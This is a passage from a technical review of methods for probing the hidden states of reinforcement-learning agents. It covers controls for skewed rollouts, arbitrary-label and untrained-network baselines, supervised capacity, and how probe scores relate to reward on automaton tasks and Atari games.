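The four that dropped out score higher on random play. Skewed rollouts can produce this pattern too, because they give the probe too few examples of rare states. Recovery averaged over agents that mostly stay in one state is also noisy.

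The net increase comes entirely from permutation automata, where gaps rise from 86 to 93; among the others, they fall from 20 to 19. This fits an explanation based on the routes to each state, though Allchin does not test it. Once the states of a permutation automaton are equally likely, the most recent random symbols carry no information about its current state. An agent's own choices can make recent symbols informative, as the repeating agent's do, so a network with a short memory would score better on its own play than on random play. In many other automata, recent symbols largely determine the state under any policy, so changing the data matters less.

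He also repeated the count on random play with other cut-offs:

| Recovery cut-off | Gaps, own play | Gaps, random play | Precision, own play | Precision, random play | Recall, own play | Recall, random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86 | 96 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 104 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 112 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 112 | 120 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
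| 0.7 | 116 | 125 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The random-play probe has higher precision at every cut-off, but its recall is slightly lower at 0.6, so his conclusion that it is sharper at every cut-off is true of precision but not of recall. The number of gaps among the other 50 automata never changes by more than two, so most or all of the extra gaps at each cut-off are in permutation automata. At 0.7, only 4 of the 103 permutation automata still pass.

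The counts don't measure how far individual scores fall, and some fall a long way. On mod_5, one of the curated tasks, recovery drops from 0.48 on the agents' own play to 0.26 on random play. The raw gap falls much less, from +0.24 to about +0.20, because the five remainders are almost equally common in random play, which leaves more room above the baseline. Scores at the extremes do not change with the choice of data. The barcode task mined_ean stays at chance with all four probes, and tasks such as ends_with_101, where the state is readable but the agents play poorly, stay fully decodable.

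Average coverage is at least 93%, so missing states are not the main reason for the differences. State skew and history skew are both still possible reasons. Balanced accuracies on both kinds of play for the ten automata that joined would help separate their effects.

### Was the first score too high, or is the second too low?

The probe may score lower on random play because the agent's habits inflated the on-policy score, or because the network tracks the state on the kinds of histories it was trained on but not on unfamiliar ones. In either case the state is hard to read on random play, but only the first explanation makes the on-policy probe misleading about how the network handles familiar episodes.

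Unfamiliar histories are a smaller concern in Allchin's setting, because half the symbols in training were already random. With two symbols, each has a probability of at least 0.25 at every step, whatever the agent's policy. Any run of six symbols therefore has a probability of at least 1 in 4,096. A training run contains about 5 million stretches of six symbols, so even the one least likely under the agent's policy appears about 1,200 times. Longer histories are mostly new under either kind of play, so the network has to generalise to them in both cases.

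In random play, the steps marked as the network's own include symbols that its policy might almost never pick. The network received many such steps early in training, when its choices were still close to random, but few later.

The other results give some evidence that random play does not disrupt the networks in general. If it did, scores should also fall on tasks that need only a short memory, but ends_with_101 stayed fully decodable. This evidence is limited because errors can persist much longer in mod_5.

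A better control would run the random-play probe on the agents Allchin trained with the privileged loss, which teaches the network the true state. These agents also learned from their own play, so random histories should be about as unfamiliar to them as to the agents trained only on reward. If their recovery on mod_5 stayed high, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation for the fall to 0.26 in the reward-only agents. Allchin does not report this comparison.

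The concern is much more serious in a maze. A skilled agent walks down a 50-square corridor in about 50 steps, but one that moves forwards or backwards at random needs about 2,500 on average, so random episodes of ordinary length would contain almost no examples from the far end. The network has also probably had little training on aimless wandering since the early stages. Random play therefore misses the states that matter most and replaces them with histories the network was not trained to handle. Many games have the same problem because a random player loses before reaching the later stages.

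### Other ways to broaden the data

**Mixing in random actions.** A researcher can replace each of the agent's actions with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. This keeps the episodes closer to normal play and still reaches the later stages of a game. In the alternating parity game, the shortcut stays right until a random symbol breaks one of the agent's pairs, and another broken pair can make it right again. After $n$ pairs, its accuracy is

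$$\frac{1+(1-\varepsilon)^n}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this averages 0.76 over a 16-symbol episode and 0.58 over a 64-symbol one, while a network that counts stays at 1.0. Much of the misleading score would therefore remain with short episodes. Trying several values of $\varepsilon$, rather than one, shows how quickly the score falls as the agent's habits weaken.

Resampling or reweighting the steps so that each state counts equally corrects for uneven visits to states but not for uneven histories, so a probe on the repeating agent would still get a perfect score.

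In principle, weights can correct history skew as well. Each history gets the ratio of its probability under random play to its probability under the agent's policy:

$$w(x) = \prod_{i}\frac{1/|\Sigma|}{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)},$$

where the product runs over the steps the agent controlled, and $x_i$ is the history before its choice $a_i$. These weights quickly become too uneven to use. If the policy picks its preferred symbol of two with probability 0.9, the average squared weight is 2.78 after one choice and about 3,500 after eight. Roughly 3,500 of the agent's episodes would then be worth one random episode for estimating a score at that point. A policy that never picks the other symbol leaves some histories out entirely, and no weight can bring them back.

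The most targeted method uses matched histories, which are constructed to separate the state from the suspected shortcut. For example, an episode by the repeating agent might begin 11 00 11. Changing only the first symbol gives 01 00 11. The agent's first choice now breaks its habit, but every later pair still follows it. From the third step on, the shortcut gives the wrong answer every time, while a running count is still right. Because only one choice is unusual, a failure here is harder to blame on unfamiliar input than a failure on random play.

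More generally, a researcher can select histories so that each run of recent symbols occurs equally often with every state. This works for parity and for mod_k with odd k, but it is impossible for ends_with_101, because the last three symbols determine the state. The main drawback of matching is that the researcher has to guess the shortcut in advance. Random play doesn't require that guess, so it is a better first check when the task allows it.

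### Atari and world models

Anand and colleagues ran their Atari benchmark on two sources of data, a random agent and a trained PPO agent that takes a random action 20% of the time. The table gives the average F1 over 22 games and the results for four of them, with the random agent's score before the arrow and the PPO agent's after it:

| | Most common value | Untrained network | Their own network | Trained on the labels |
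|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.44 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.82 → 0.78 |
| Breakout | 0.17 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 0.66 | 0.94 → 0.87 |
| Qbert | 0.29 → 0.06 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.73 → 0.48 | 0.76 → 0.65 |
| Boxing | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.19 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.66 | 0.83 → 0.87 |
| Pitfall | 0.07 → 0.16 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.60 → 0.74 | 0.83 → 0.92 |

Scores are lower on average on the trained agent's data, the opposite of the result for the ten automata. The constant guess also does slightly worse on the trained agent's data, so skilled play seems to produce more varied frames than random play in many of these games. Boxing and Pitfall show the opposite pattern, so whether random play makes the labels harder or easier to predict has to be checked for each game.

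The untrained network gives the clearest evidence that the data matter. It learned nothing from either source, so training can't explain its average drop of 0.06. Their own network's average drops by the same amount, but it covers a similar share of the distance from the constant guess to the network trained on the labels, 79% on random data and 76% on the trained agent's data. Someone comparing the raw scores of two networks probed on different sources could easily mistake the effect of the data for a difference between the networks.

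Most of these networks are not agents. In a separate test, Anand and colleagues probed the PPO agents' features, using only those agents' data. The average F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for the untrained network. They call this result preliminary. Without the same test on random frames, we can't tell how much of the low score depends on the agents' play.

For continuous control, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept each random action close to the previous one and added bursts of strong action, because independent random pushes on a cart would largely cancel out and barely swing the pole. They started episodes from widely spread positions and angles, and on CartPole they applied a correction to keep the cart away from the ends of its track. Other researchers could copy this approach wherever uniform actions explore poorly.

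The paper also uses episodes from an expert policy and compares how often each source produces each position, speed and reward. The probing data include both sources, but the paper doesn't report probe scores for each one separately, so readers can't tell how much visitation changes the result.

The researchers also tested how well three world models predicted their own internal states in the random episodes. They compared each predicted state with the one the model formed from the actual observations, scoring a perfect match as 100. On CartPole with camera images, predicting ten steps ahead, LeWM scored 97, DreamerV3 64 and TD-MPC2 30. These gaps may partly reflect how familiar each model was with random play. Half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same random process as the test episodes, while the other two models learned from play aimed at earning reward.

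Familiarity may therefore explain part of LeWM's lead, but probably not most of it. When the models received the true physical state instead of images, DreamerV3 scored 95 and TD-MPC2 scored 97 on the same test. Random episodes did not seriously disrupt their predictions from physical state, although unfamiliar images might cause more trouble than unfamiliar positions and speeds. Scoring all three models on the expert episodes as well would show how much of the difference depends on the data.

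## Ruling out other explanations of a high or low score

Repeating the probe on random play tests whether the agent's habits explain a high score. High scores can also have other explanations, and low scores have some of their own. Most of the checks below reuse the same episodes and need only another quick fit. Only the supervised capacity check requires training another network.

### Did the probe work out the answer by itself?

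A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might compute the state from other information in the features even if the network has not computed it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a language network in which a word's vector depends on its sentence.

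"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" introduced a *control task* for comparison. Each distinct word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. ELMo, the language model being probed, can't have learned these pairings, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

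| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from its greater ability to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during fitting, did not reliably help.

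The main objection to selectivity is that accuracy on the control task also depends on the features. Hewitt and Liang's own results show this. They ran the same linear probe on two layers of ELMo and on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors. The control accuracies below follow from their figures:

| Features | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
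| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe has the same capacity in each row, yet its selectivity varies by more than 10 points, mostly because some features make the identity of the word easier to read. Hewitt and Liang use this difference to argue that the probe relies less on word identity in the second layer. That interpretation is reasonable, but it means that either the probe or the features can cause low selectivity. Selectivity is therefore more useful for choosing between probes on the same features than for ranking networks.

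### Control labels for rollouts

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them. For example, if we treat each symbol in an automaton task as a word, parity has only two words. Any labelling of them is constant or depends only on the latest symbol, so a linear probe could get it right with little capacity to memorise.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used a different control. Its small sequence networks were trained directly on the correct state, so they are not agents, but their tasks resemble the automata here. The first task is parity. In the second, S3, each symbol rearranges three objects, and the state is one of their six orders. In the third, Dyck, the symbols are brackets, and the state is the nesting depth, from 0 to 10.

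The control keeps each sequence's labels together and in order, but assigns them to a different sequence. Under this shuffle, a probe can still learn that some states are more common at some positions. The right comparison is therefore the accuracy of the best guess for each position, averaged over $T$ positions:

$$\text{base}_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_q P(q_t = q).$$

This can't be lower than the majority baseline, which has to use the same guess at every position:

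$$\text{maj} = \max_q \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(q_t=q) \;\le\; \text{base}_{\text{pos}}.$$

Jiang repeated the shuffle ten times across three training runs for each type of network:

| Task | States | Best guess from position | Probes on shuffled labels | Probes on real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 0.500 | 0.498–0.502 | 0.9997–1.000 |
| Dyck | 11 | 0.242 | 0.242–0.243 | 1.000 |
| S3 | 6 | 0.177 | 0.175–0.179 | at least 0.938 |

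The Dyck baseline is far above 1/11, partly because each bracket changes the depth by one. After an odd number of brackets, the depth has to be odd, which rules out about half the states. Shuffling single steps would destroy this pattern and make the control too easy to beat.

When rollouts differ in length, the shuffle should swap labels only between episodes of the same length. The shuffle can also reveal a leak between the fitting and test sets. If a researcher splits the data by step and the state stays the same throughout each episode, a probe that memorises 180 episodes can memorise their shuffled labels just as well. Its accuracy on the shuffled labels would then be close to 100%, and its selectivity close to zero.

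With a split by episode, however, almost any probe will pass this test. Each held-out episode has another episode's labels, so no function of the features can predict them better than position does. For example, a powerful probe given 16 stored symbols could score 1.0 on the real parity labels and about 0.5 on the shuffled ones, even though it computed the parity itself. Passing Jiang's shuffle is therefore good evidence against leaks and positional guessing, but weak evidence against a probe that computes the answer.

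Hewitt and Liang's control is harder to pass because its arbitrary labels follow a rule that also holds on the test data. A closer equivalent for rollouts would assign a random state to each possible sequence of the last four symbols (16 sequences if there are two symbols). If a probe predicts these labels about as well as the true state, it can compute a lot from stored symbols, and we should interpret its score on the true state more cautiously. The earlier objection still applies, because any probe would score low on the control if the network stored only the running count.

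Allchin's method includes a selectivity check, but he reports figures only for his language model experiments. For the GRU agents, the main protection against this explanation is that the probe is linear, so it cannot compute parity from separately stored symbols on evenly sampled strings.

### Could the inputs alone give the same score?

A network's features usually contain some of its latest input. If that input almost determines the state, a probe can score well without the network's processing. We can measure how well the input alone predicts the state by fitting a second probe directly on the inputs, using the same episodes, labels and split.

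On ends_with_101, for example, the state is the length of the matched pattern, from 0 to 3. The following scores are for the best possible guesses on long random strings:

| Information available | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority baseline) | 0.375 | 0 |
| Last symbol | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| Last two symbols | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| Last three symbols | 1.000 | 1.00 |

A network that retained only two symbols would easily pass Allchin's recovery threshold of 0.5. This doesn't make the label wrong, because the state on this task is a summary of the last three symbols. But high recovery here is evidence of a short memory, and gives little evidence about whether the same network could keep a running count. On mod_2, the state is the latest symbol, so the baseline from one symbol is already 1.0 and the probe cannot beat it.

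The time step can also help predict the state. On mined_ean, the barcode task, half of the 20 states probably belong to odd steps and half to even ones. If all 20 were equally common, the constant guess would be right 5% of the time, and knowing the step would raise this to 10%. That gain of 0.05 is larger than the +0.03 gap for Allchin's probe, so even this small gap may reflect only the alternation and not the remainder. A linear baseline needs a separate input for each step to detect such a pattern, because it can't extract the alternation from the step number alone.

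Inputs need to be tested together as well as separately. One example is the agent from earlier that repeats chance's last symbol while the turns strictly alternate. On long episodes, a probe on the last symbol alone is right about 75% of the time, as is a probe on the time step alone, and neither noticeably beats the majority baseline. A probe on both inputs is always right, because the time step determines who picked the symbol. Testing the inputs together therefore exposes the shortcut without any new episodes.

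A tie between the two probes does not show that the network has only the shortcut, because an agent that keeps a running count can produce the same rollouts. The researcher needs random play or matched histories to settle the question.

A baseline can reveal an unexpected clue, as in Jiang's bracket experiments. One probe predicted the type of the innermost open bracket just after a closing bracket had exposed an opening bracket from at least eight symbols earlier. Baseline accuracy was 0.496 using the current symbol and 0.499 using the position, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance with two bracket types. Using the total number of brackets of each kind, however, it was 0.755.

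Jiang therefore built a test set in which these counts and the last four symbols were the same for both answers, so the baselines scored exactly 0.5. On this set, a probe on the third of four layers scored 0.96 for Transformers trained to identify the bracket and 0.54 for Transformers trained only to predict the depth. The 0.96 can't come from the counts, though its spread of 0.058 between training runs is fairly large.

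In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues used a probe on the raw observation as a baseline. The observation describes each square with seven numbers, from which the probe predicted how the agent would later move or push boxes there. This baseline is stricter than always answering "never", because a linear probe can give that answer with its weights set to zero, and can do better whenever the presence of a wall, box or target helps predict what the agent will do.

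Probes on the agent's features did far better than these baselines. Reading a block of nine squares instead of one helped the baseline considerably but not the probe on the features, which suggests that the network had already combined information from neighbouring squares.

The comparison is still somewhat uneven, because the network has processed the whole board and the baseline is given at most nine squares. A linear probe on so few squares also can't compute a route around walls. If the hidden-state probe beats this baseline, the network has done some useful processing, but the result doesn't show what kind. A flexible classifier on the entire board would be harder to beat, but it could learn to solve much of the puzzle itself, so failing to beat it would not show that the agent lacks a plan.

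### Would an untrained network do as well?

A network with random weights still passes on information about its inputs. To find out how much of the score this explains, a researcher can give the same architecture random weights, feed it the same episodes and fit a new probe. The episodes must be the same because an untrained network would play almost at random if it chose its own actions, which would change the data too. Ideally, the researcher would repeat this with several sets of random weights.

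Anand and colleagues included this baseline in their Atari benchmark. On frames from random agents, more than half of their trained network's lead over the constant guess was available without training. The share depends heavily on the type of variable, as the average F1 scores show:

| Type of variable | Most common value | Untrained | Their network | Share of the lead available without training |
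|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects, such as balls | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 14% |
| The player's position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 41% |
| Other positions | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 65% |
| Score, clock, lives and displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 61% |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 67% |

The trained network scores 0.58 for the player's position, and the untrained network scores the same for displays. Without the baseline, the two results would look like equal achievements.

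Training can also make a variable harder to read. A network trained to compress and reconstruct the screen averaged 0.40, slightly below the untrained network's 0.44. In the game Freeway, it scored 0.01, while the untrained network scored 0.50. The preliminary result for the PPO agents in the previous section fits this pattern.

For automata, an untrained GRU probably retains a trace of the last few symbols. This might be enough to score well on ends_with_101, but it should help little with parity after many random symbols. Allchin does not report such a baseline for his GRU agents. The closest substitute is his agents trained with A2C, a weaker method than PPO. In his basic setting, they earned rewards close to those of random play, and their probe gaps were only +0.01 on parity and +0.02 on mod_3. The architecture alone is therefore unlikely to produce PPO's larger gaps on these tasks.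 There is no similar evidence for tasks that need only a short memory.

A tie with an untrained network doesn't prove that training added nothing. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the untrained network scored within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer, but its control accuracy was 10.5 points higher. The probe may have reached similar scores in different ways on the two sets of features. One way to find out would be to compare the two sets on new kinds of episodes.

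### Can the architecture hold the state?

The simplest explanation for a low score is that the network is incapable of representing the state. *Supervised capacity*, the score of the same architecture when trained directly on the true state, tests this.

Allchin's GRU reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on strings four times as long as those in training. A network that sees only a fixed window of recent symbols did no better than chance on long strings, and a plain Transformer scored 0.54 on parity, where chance is 0.5. The architecture might therefore explain a low probe score on long parity episodes for an agent built on either of these, but not for the GRU agents.

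A high capacity is convincing because it shows that suitable weights exist, while a low one shows only that a particular training run failed to find them. Allchin encountered this problem with mined_ean, where the supervised network underfitted with his default of 10,000 training samples. With 104,000, its accuracy was 1.0 on both ordinary and longer strings.

This task has 20 states and 10 symbols, so it has 200 transitions to learn, compared with four for parity. If Allchin had stopped at 10,000 samples, he might have concluded that the GRU was too small. Since the larger run succeeded, the agent's near-chance probe score counts as a failure to learn the state from reward. Lack of experience is not an obvious explanation for that failure, because the standard training run covers about 384,000 episodes.

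Supervised capacity does not rule out that an agent might hold less of the state because it also needs its memory for other tasks. A network trained only to predict the state can use all 128 numbers of its memory for that, while an agent also has to choose actions and estimate its future reward. The agents that Allchin trained with the privileged loss do all three. On mod_5, their gap was about +0.47, compared with +0.24 for agents trained only on reward, so having to choose actions and estimate reward does not prevent a network from holding much more of the state than the reward-only agents do.

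### Is the state there in a nonlinear form?

Suppose the features contain two bits, and the state is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression finds no useful weights and is right half the time. A network with two hidden units can be right every time. The linear probe would then score low because of how the state is encoded, even though the features contain it.

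Allchin's one-hidden-layer probe (an MLP) removed only 3 of the 106 perception gaps on the agents' own play, none of them in permutation automata. Nonlinear encoding is therefore a poor explanation for most of his low scores.

Jiang found equally small differences where the state was already easy to read. At the main layer for each of four task-network combinations, an MLP improved accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points. But at the first layer of one network on the bracket task, the improvement was about 6 points. Part of the encoding there was nonlinear and became linear in later layers, so how much an MLP adds can depend on the layer. Allchin probes the features from which the policy computes its action, where a linear form would be most directly useful.

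If the MLP also fails, that is fairly good evidence that the state is missing or hard to extract. Success is weaker evidence, because the network may hold the state nonlinearly or the MLP may have computed it from stored symbols. Control labels based on recent symbols can help distinguish these two cases. If the MLP gains about as much on these labels as on the true state, its extra capacity may explain the improvement.

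An MLP probe can also score low because it is harder to fit. In Jiang's networks that were trained only to predict whether brackets were deeply nested, the MLP scored lower than the linear probe at identifying the type of the innermost bracket (0.525 compared with 0.560 at one layer). Before trusting a low MLP score, a researcher can test the same probe on artificial features that contain the state in a known nonlinear form. If the probe fails there too, it needs more data or better settings.

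### Are the labels finer than the task requires?

A network may score low because the labels separate states that are equivalent for the task. Suppose an automaton counts 1s in a cycle of four, but accepts whenever the count is even. Counts 0 and 2 are then interchangeable, and so are 1 and 3. A network that tracks only parity has all the information the task requires, but a probe can only guess between two labels at each step. If the four counts are equally common, the probe's accuracy is 0.5 and its recovery is 0.33, which Allchin would classify as a perception gap. After the interchangeable states are merged, accuracy and recovery are both 1.0.

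Thirty-three of the 153 random automata are not in their smallest form, but this concern applies only to the ten that have interchangeable states the agent can reach.

Allchin used the oracle to merge states more aggressively than this. He put two states in the same group if, for every possible number of remaining steps, they had the same best achievable success rate and the same set of optimal actions. This reduced the number of states in 28 automata, including all ten with interchangeable states. He then rescored the saved networks with the merged labels. No automaton changed category, and the number of perception gaps stayed at 106.

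All the curated tasks are already in their smallest form, so interchangeable states can't explain the low scores on mod_11 or mined_ean. But even the merged labels may separate states that an agent doesn't need to tell apart at a given moment to play well. On mod_3 with one step left, the right move is 0 at remainder 0 and 1 at remainder 1, and both moves fail at remainder 2. A network could therefore treat remainders 0 and 2 alike at that point without losing reward. Allchin's rule keeps them separate because it merges states only if they match at every number of remaining steps. So he presents the merged labels as a robustness check, not as the minimum an agent must represent.

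A more lenient test would group states by their optimal actions alone, separately for each number of remaining steps. This could show whether an agent has the information it needs for its next move, but it could not replace the full labels, because a network that retains only that information may lack what it needs for later moves.

The first four checks in this table apply to high scores and the last three to low ones:

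| Check | Question it answers | Result that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels based on recent symbols | Could the probe compute the state from stored symbols? | The probe predicts the arbitrary labels about as well as the state |
| Labels shuffled by whole episode | Does the score come from a leak or from positional guessing? | Accuracy on the shuffled labels is close to the real score |
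| Probe on the time step, recent symbols or raw observation | Do the inputs already reveal the state? | The inputs alone give about the same accuracy |
| Untrained network on the same episodes | Did training make the state easier to read? | The untrained network scores about as well |
| Supervised capacity | Can the architecture represent the state? | Accuracy stays low even with much more data and training |
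| MLP probe | Do the features hold the state nonlinearly? | The MLP does much better on the state, but not on the arbitrary labels |
| Merged states | Do the labels include distinctions the task never needs? | Recovery rises above the threshold after merging |

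## What a reading says about the agent: reward, control and use of the state

A probe score that passes all these checks still describes only the agent's features. To find out how useful those features are to the agent, we also need to know how well it plays and whether its choices depend on the state that the probe decodes.

### Crossing the probe with reward

Allchin sorts his 153 random automata by two scores, each averaged over the training runs. One is recovery, with a cut-off of 0.5, and the other is oracle-normalised reward, with a cut-off of 0.85. The counts in each cell follow from his results:

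| | Reward at least 0.85 | Reward below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery at least 0.5 | 26 (solved) | 21 (planning gap) |
| Recovery below 0.5 | 2 (reward without the state) | 104 (neither) |

His term *perception gap* covers both cells in the bottom row, because the supervised networks showed that the architecture could have held the state. In a *planning gap*, a linear probe can read the state but the agent's reward is well below the best possible.

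The split between solved automata and planning gaps is sensitive to the reward cut-off and to how reward is scaled. Moving the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the number of planning gaps from 15 to 31. If we keep the cut-off at 0.85 but rescale reward so that random play scores 0, planning gaps make up 34 of the 47 automata with a readable state. The number of perception gaps stays at 106 throughout, because it depends only on the probe.

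### Two ways to play badly

Two of the curated tasks show how the reward gap differs from the probe gap. On the barcode task mined_ean, the agent's normalised reward falls 0.82 short of the optimum, but its probe gap is only +0.03. On ends_with_1000, its reward is also poor, at 0.41, but its probe gap is +0.62.

On mined_ean, an agent that tracks the checksum can always fix it if it picks the last digit, and otherwise succeeds one time in ten, so the best achievable success rate is 0.55. Random play succeeds one time in ten, which gives a normalised reward of 0.1/0.55 = 0.18. The trained agent earns the same reward, so training brought no visible benefit.

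On ends_with_1000, each of the last four symbols has to be right. An agent that picks correctly whenever it has control gets each one right with probability 0.75, so the best possible success rate is 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32. Random play succeeds one time in 16, which is a normalised reward of 0.20. The trained agent closes only about a quarter of the gap between random play and the optimum.

This calculation also shows that the name "planning gap" can mislead. Optimal play on ends_with_1000 doesn't require the latent state. The agent sees how many steps remain, and only has to pick 1 with four steps left and 0 on the last three. If it gets one of these symbols wrong, the episode is lost and its later choices don't matter. The agent's features contain a latent state it doesn't need, and its policy doesn't properly use the number of steps left.

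Allchin suggests better representation learning for a perception gap and better policy optimisation for a planning gap, but adds that either remedy can help with both gaps.

### Can reward stand in for the probe?

From an agent's behaviour alone, one can measure how far its reward falls below the optimum and how much further it drops on longer episodes. Allchin finds that both measures correlate only weakly with the probe gap across the curated tasks, with rank correlations of −0.29 and −0.25. On the nine tasks where reward is at least 0.25 below the optimum, the probe gap ranges from +0.03 to +0.65.

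He concludes that reward and state learning are only weakly related. But if the first correlation covers all 15 curated tasks, its 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to +0.26, which includes a fairly strong negative relation. As explained earlier, neither measure is directly comparable between tasks.

On the 153 random automata, however, high reward is fairly good evidence of a readable state. Agents earn at least 0.85 on 28 of them, and 26 of those 28 agents have a readable state, compared with 21 of the other 125. The probe is most useful when reward is low, because about one in six low-reward agents still has a readable state.

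Skewed visitation may explain why some of the 26 are in that group, since ten of the 47 automata with a readable state fell below the recovery cut-off on random play.

### How the training method changes both scores

The reward of Allchin's A2C agents stayed near that of random play, and their probe scores stayed near chance. Before running PPO, he wrote down two possible explanations, that A2C was too weak or that an agent can't learn the state from a single reward at the end of an episode.

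He then varied the training method and how it assigned credit for the final reward. Under *broadcast* credit, every step receives the full final reward. Under *discounted* credit, earlier steps receive less. Each cell shows the average of five training runs with its 95% margin:

| Method and credit | Reward, parity | Probe gap, parity | Reward, mod_3 | Probe gap, mod_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 ± 0.04 | +0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | +0.02 ± 0.01 |
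| A2C, discounted | 0.65 ± 0.07 | +0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | +0.15 ± 0.12 |
| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 ± 0.14 | +0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | +0.34 ± 0.01 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 ± 0.11 | +0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.18 | +0.21 ± 0.12 |

Random play scores 0.67 on parity and 0.48 on mod_3.

He concludes that the training method matters far more than the credit scheme. This is clear on parity, where switching to PPO adds 0.12 or 0.18 to the probe gap and switching credit schemes adds 0.01 or 0.07. On mod_3 it is true only with broadcast credit. With discounted credit, PPO adds 0.06, less than the 0.13 that A2C gains from discounting. Switching to PPO also changes several things at once, including adding several passes over each batch of episodes and using a different estimate of each action's contribution, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

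With five times as much training and ten runs per task, A2C's reward on mod_3 rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe gap from +0.02 to +0.34, close to the +0.36 of agents taught the true state. On parity, reward stayed at 0.67 and the gap at +0.02. A chance-level probe can therefore mean that training stopped too early, but more training doesn't always raise it above chance.

The mod_k tasks show what happens when the number of states grows. An earlier section gave the probe gaps of agents trained only on reward as a share of the gaps of agents that also received the privileged loss. The next table sets these ratios beside reward. Random-play scores are calculated from Allchin's control leverages, and "progress" is the share of the distance from random play to the optimum that the reward-only agents covered:

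| k | Random play | Reward only | With privileged loss | Progress, reward only | Ratio of probe gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The value of 1.01 is above the optimum because of sampling error and rounding. The last two columns are very similar, even though the ratio of gaps is an imperfect measure. Within this family of tasks, agents that learn less of the state also play worse. This makes sense because an agent can't play mod_k well for odd k without the remainder, unlike ends_with_1000. How closely reward follows the amount of the state an agent learns seems to depend on whether the agent needs the state to play well.

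### A warning sign before training

Some tasks can be flagged as likely perception gaps from their transition rules alone. Parity and mod_2 both have two states and two symbols, but they differ in what a symbol does to the state:

| Task | Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity | even | even | odd |
| parity | odd | odd | even |
| mod_2 | last symbol was 0 | last symbol is 0 | last symbol is 1 |
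| mod_2 | last symbol was 1 | last symbol is 0 | last symbol is 1 |

Parity is a permutation automaton, meaning that each symbol sends the two states to different next states, so any error in the count persists. On mod_2, each symbol sends both states to the same next state, which erases any earlier error.

Allchin originally predicted difficulty from two properties together, permutation structure and low control leverage. A score built from them ranked the 15 curated tasks perfectly, but he had developed it on those same tasks. The 153 random automata provided a proper test:

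| Type of automaton | Number | Perception gap | Planning gap | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, low leverage | 65 | 56 | 5 | 4 |
| Permutation, high leverage | 38 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The test did not support leverage as a predictor of perception gaps. The original rule classed most high-leverage permutation automata as easy, but 79% of them had gaps, compared with 86% of the low-leverage ones. Permutation structure alone did predict gaps, which appeared in 86 of 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others. The rate among permutation automata was similar in both batches, at 19 of 23 in the first and 67 of 80 in the second.

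As a yes-or-no prediction, though, the rule is only modestly better than a constant guess. Predicting a gap only for permutation automata is right 76% of the time, while predicting one for every automaton would be right 69% of the time. The rule catches 81% of all gaps, but that figure depends on the deliberately large number of permutation automata. If they made up 2% of a population and failure rates stayed the same, the rule would catch only about 4% of the gaps. The rule is useful as a warning about a particular task, but a task it does not flag may still have a gap.

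Allchin also looked for permutation automata outside his own designs. The barcode checksum is one. He then extracted automata from seven real process logs, covering activities such as procurement, loan applications and hospital billing. None of the seven was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all of them. The extracted automata were small approximations of the real workflows, so they are weak evidence that such workflows are easy to learn.

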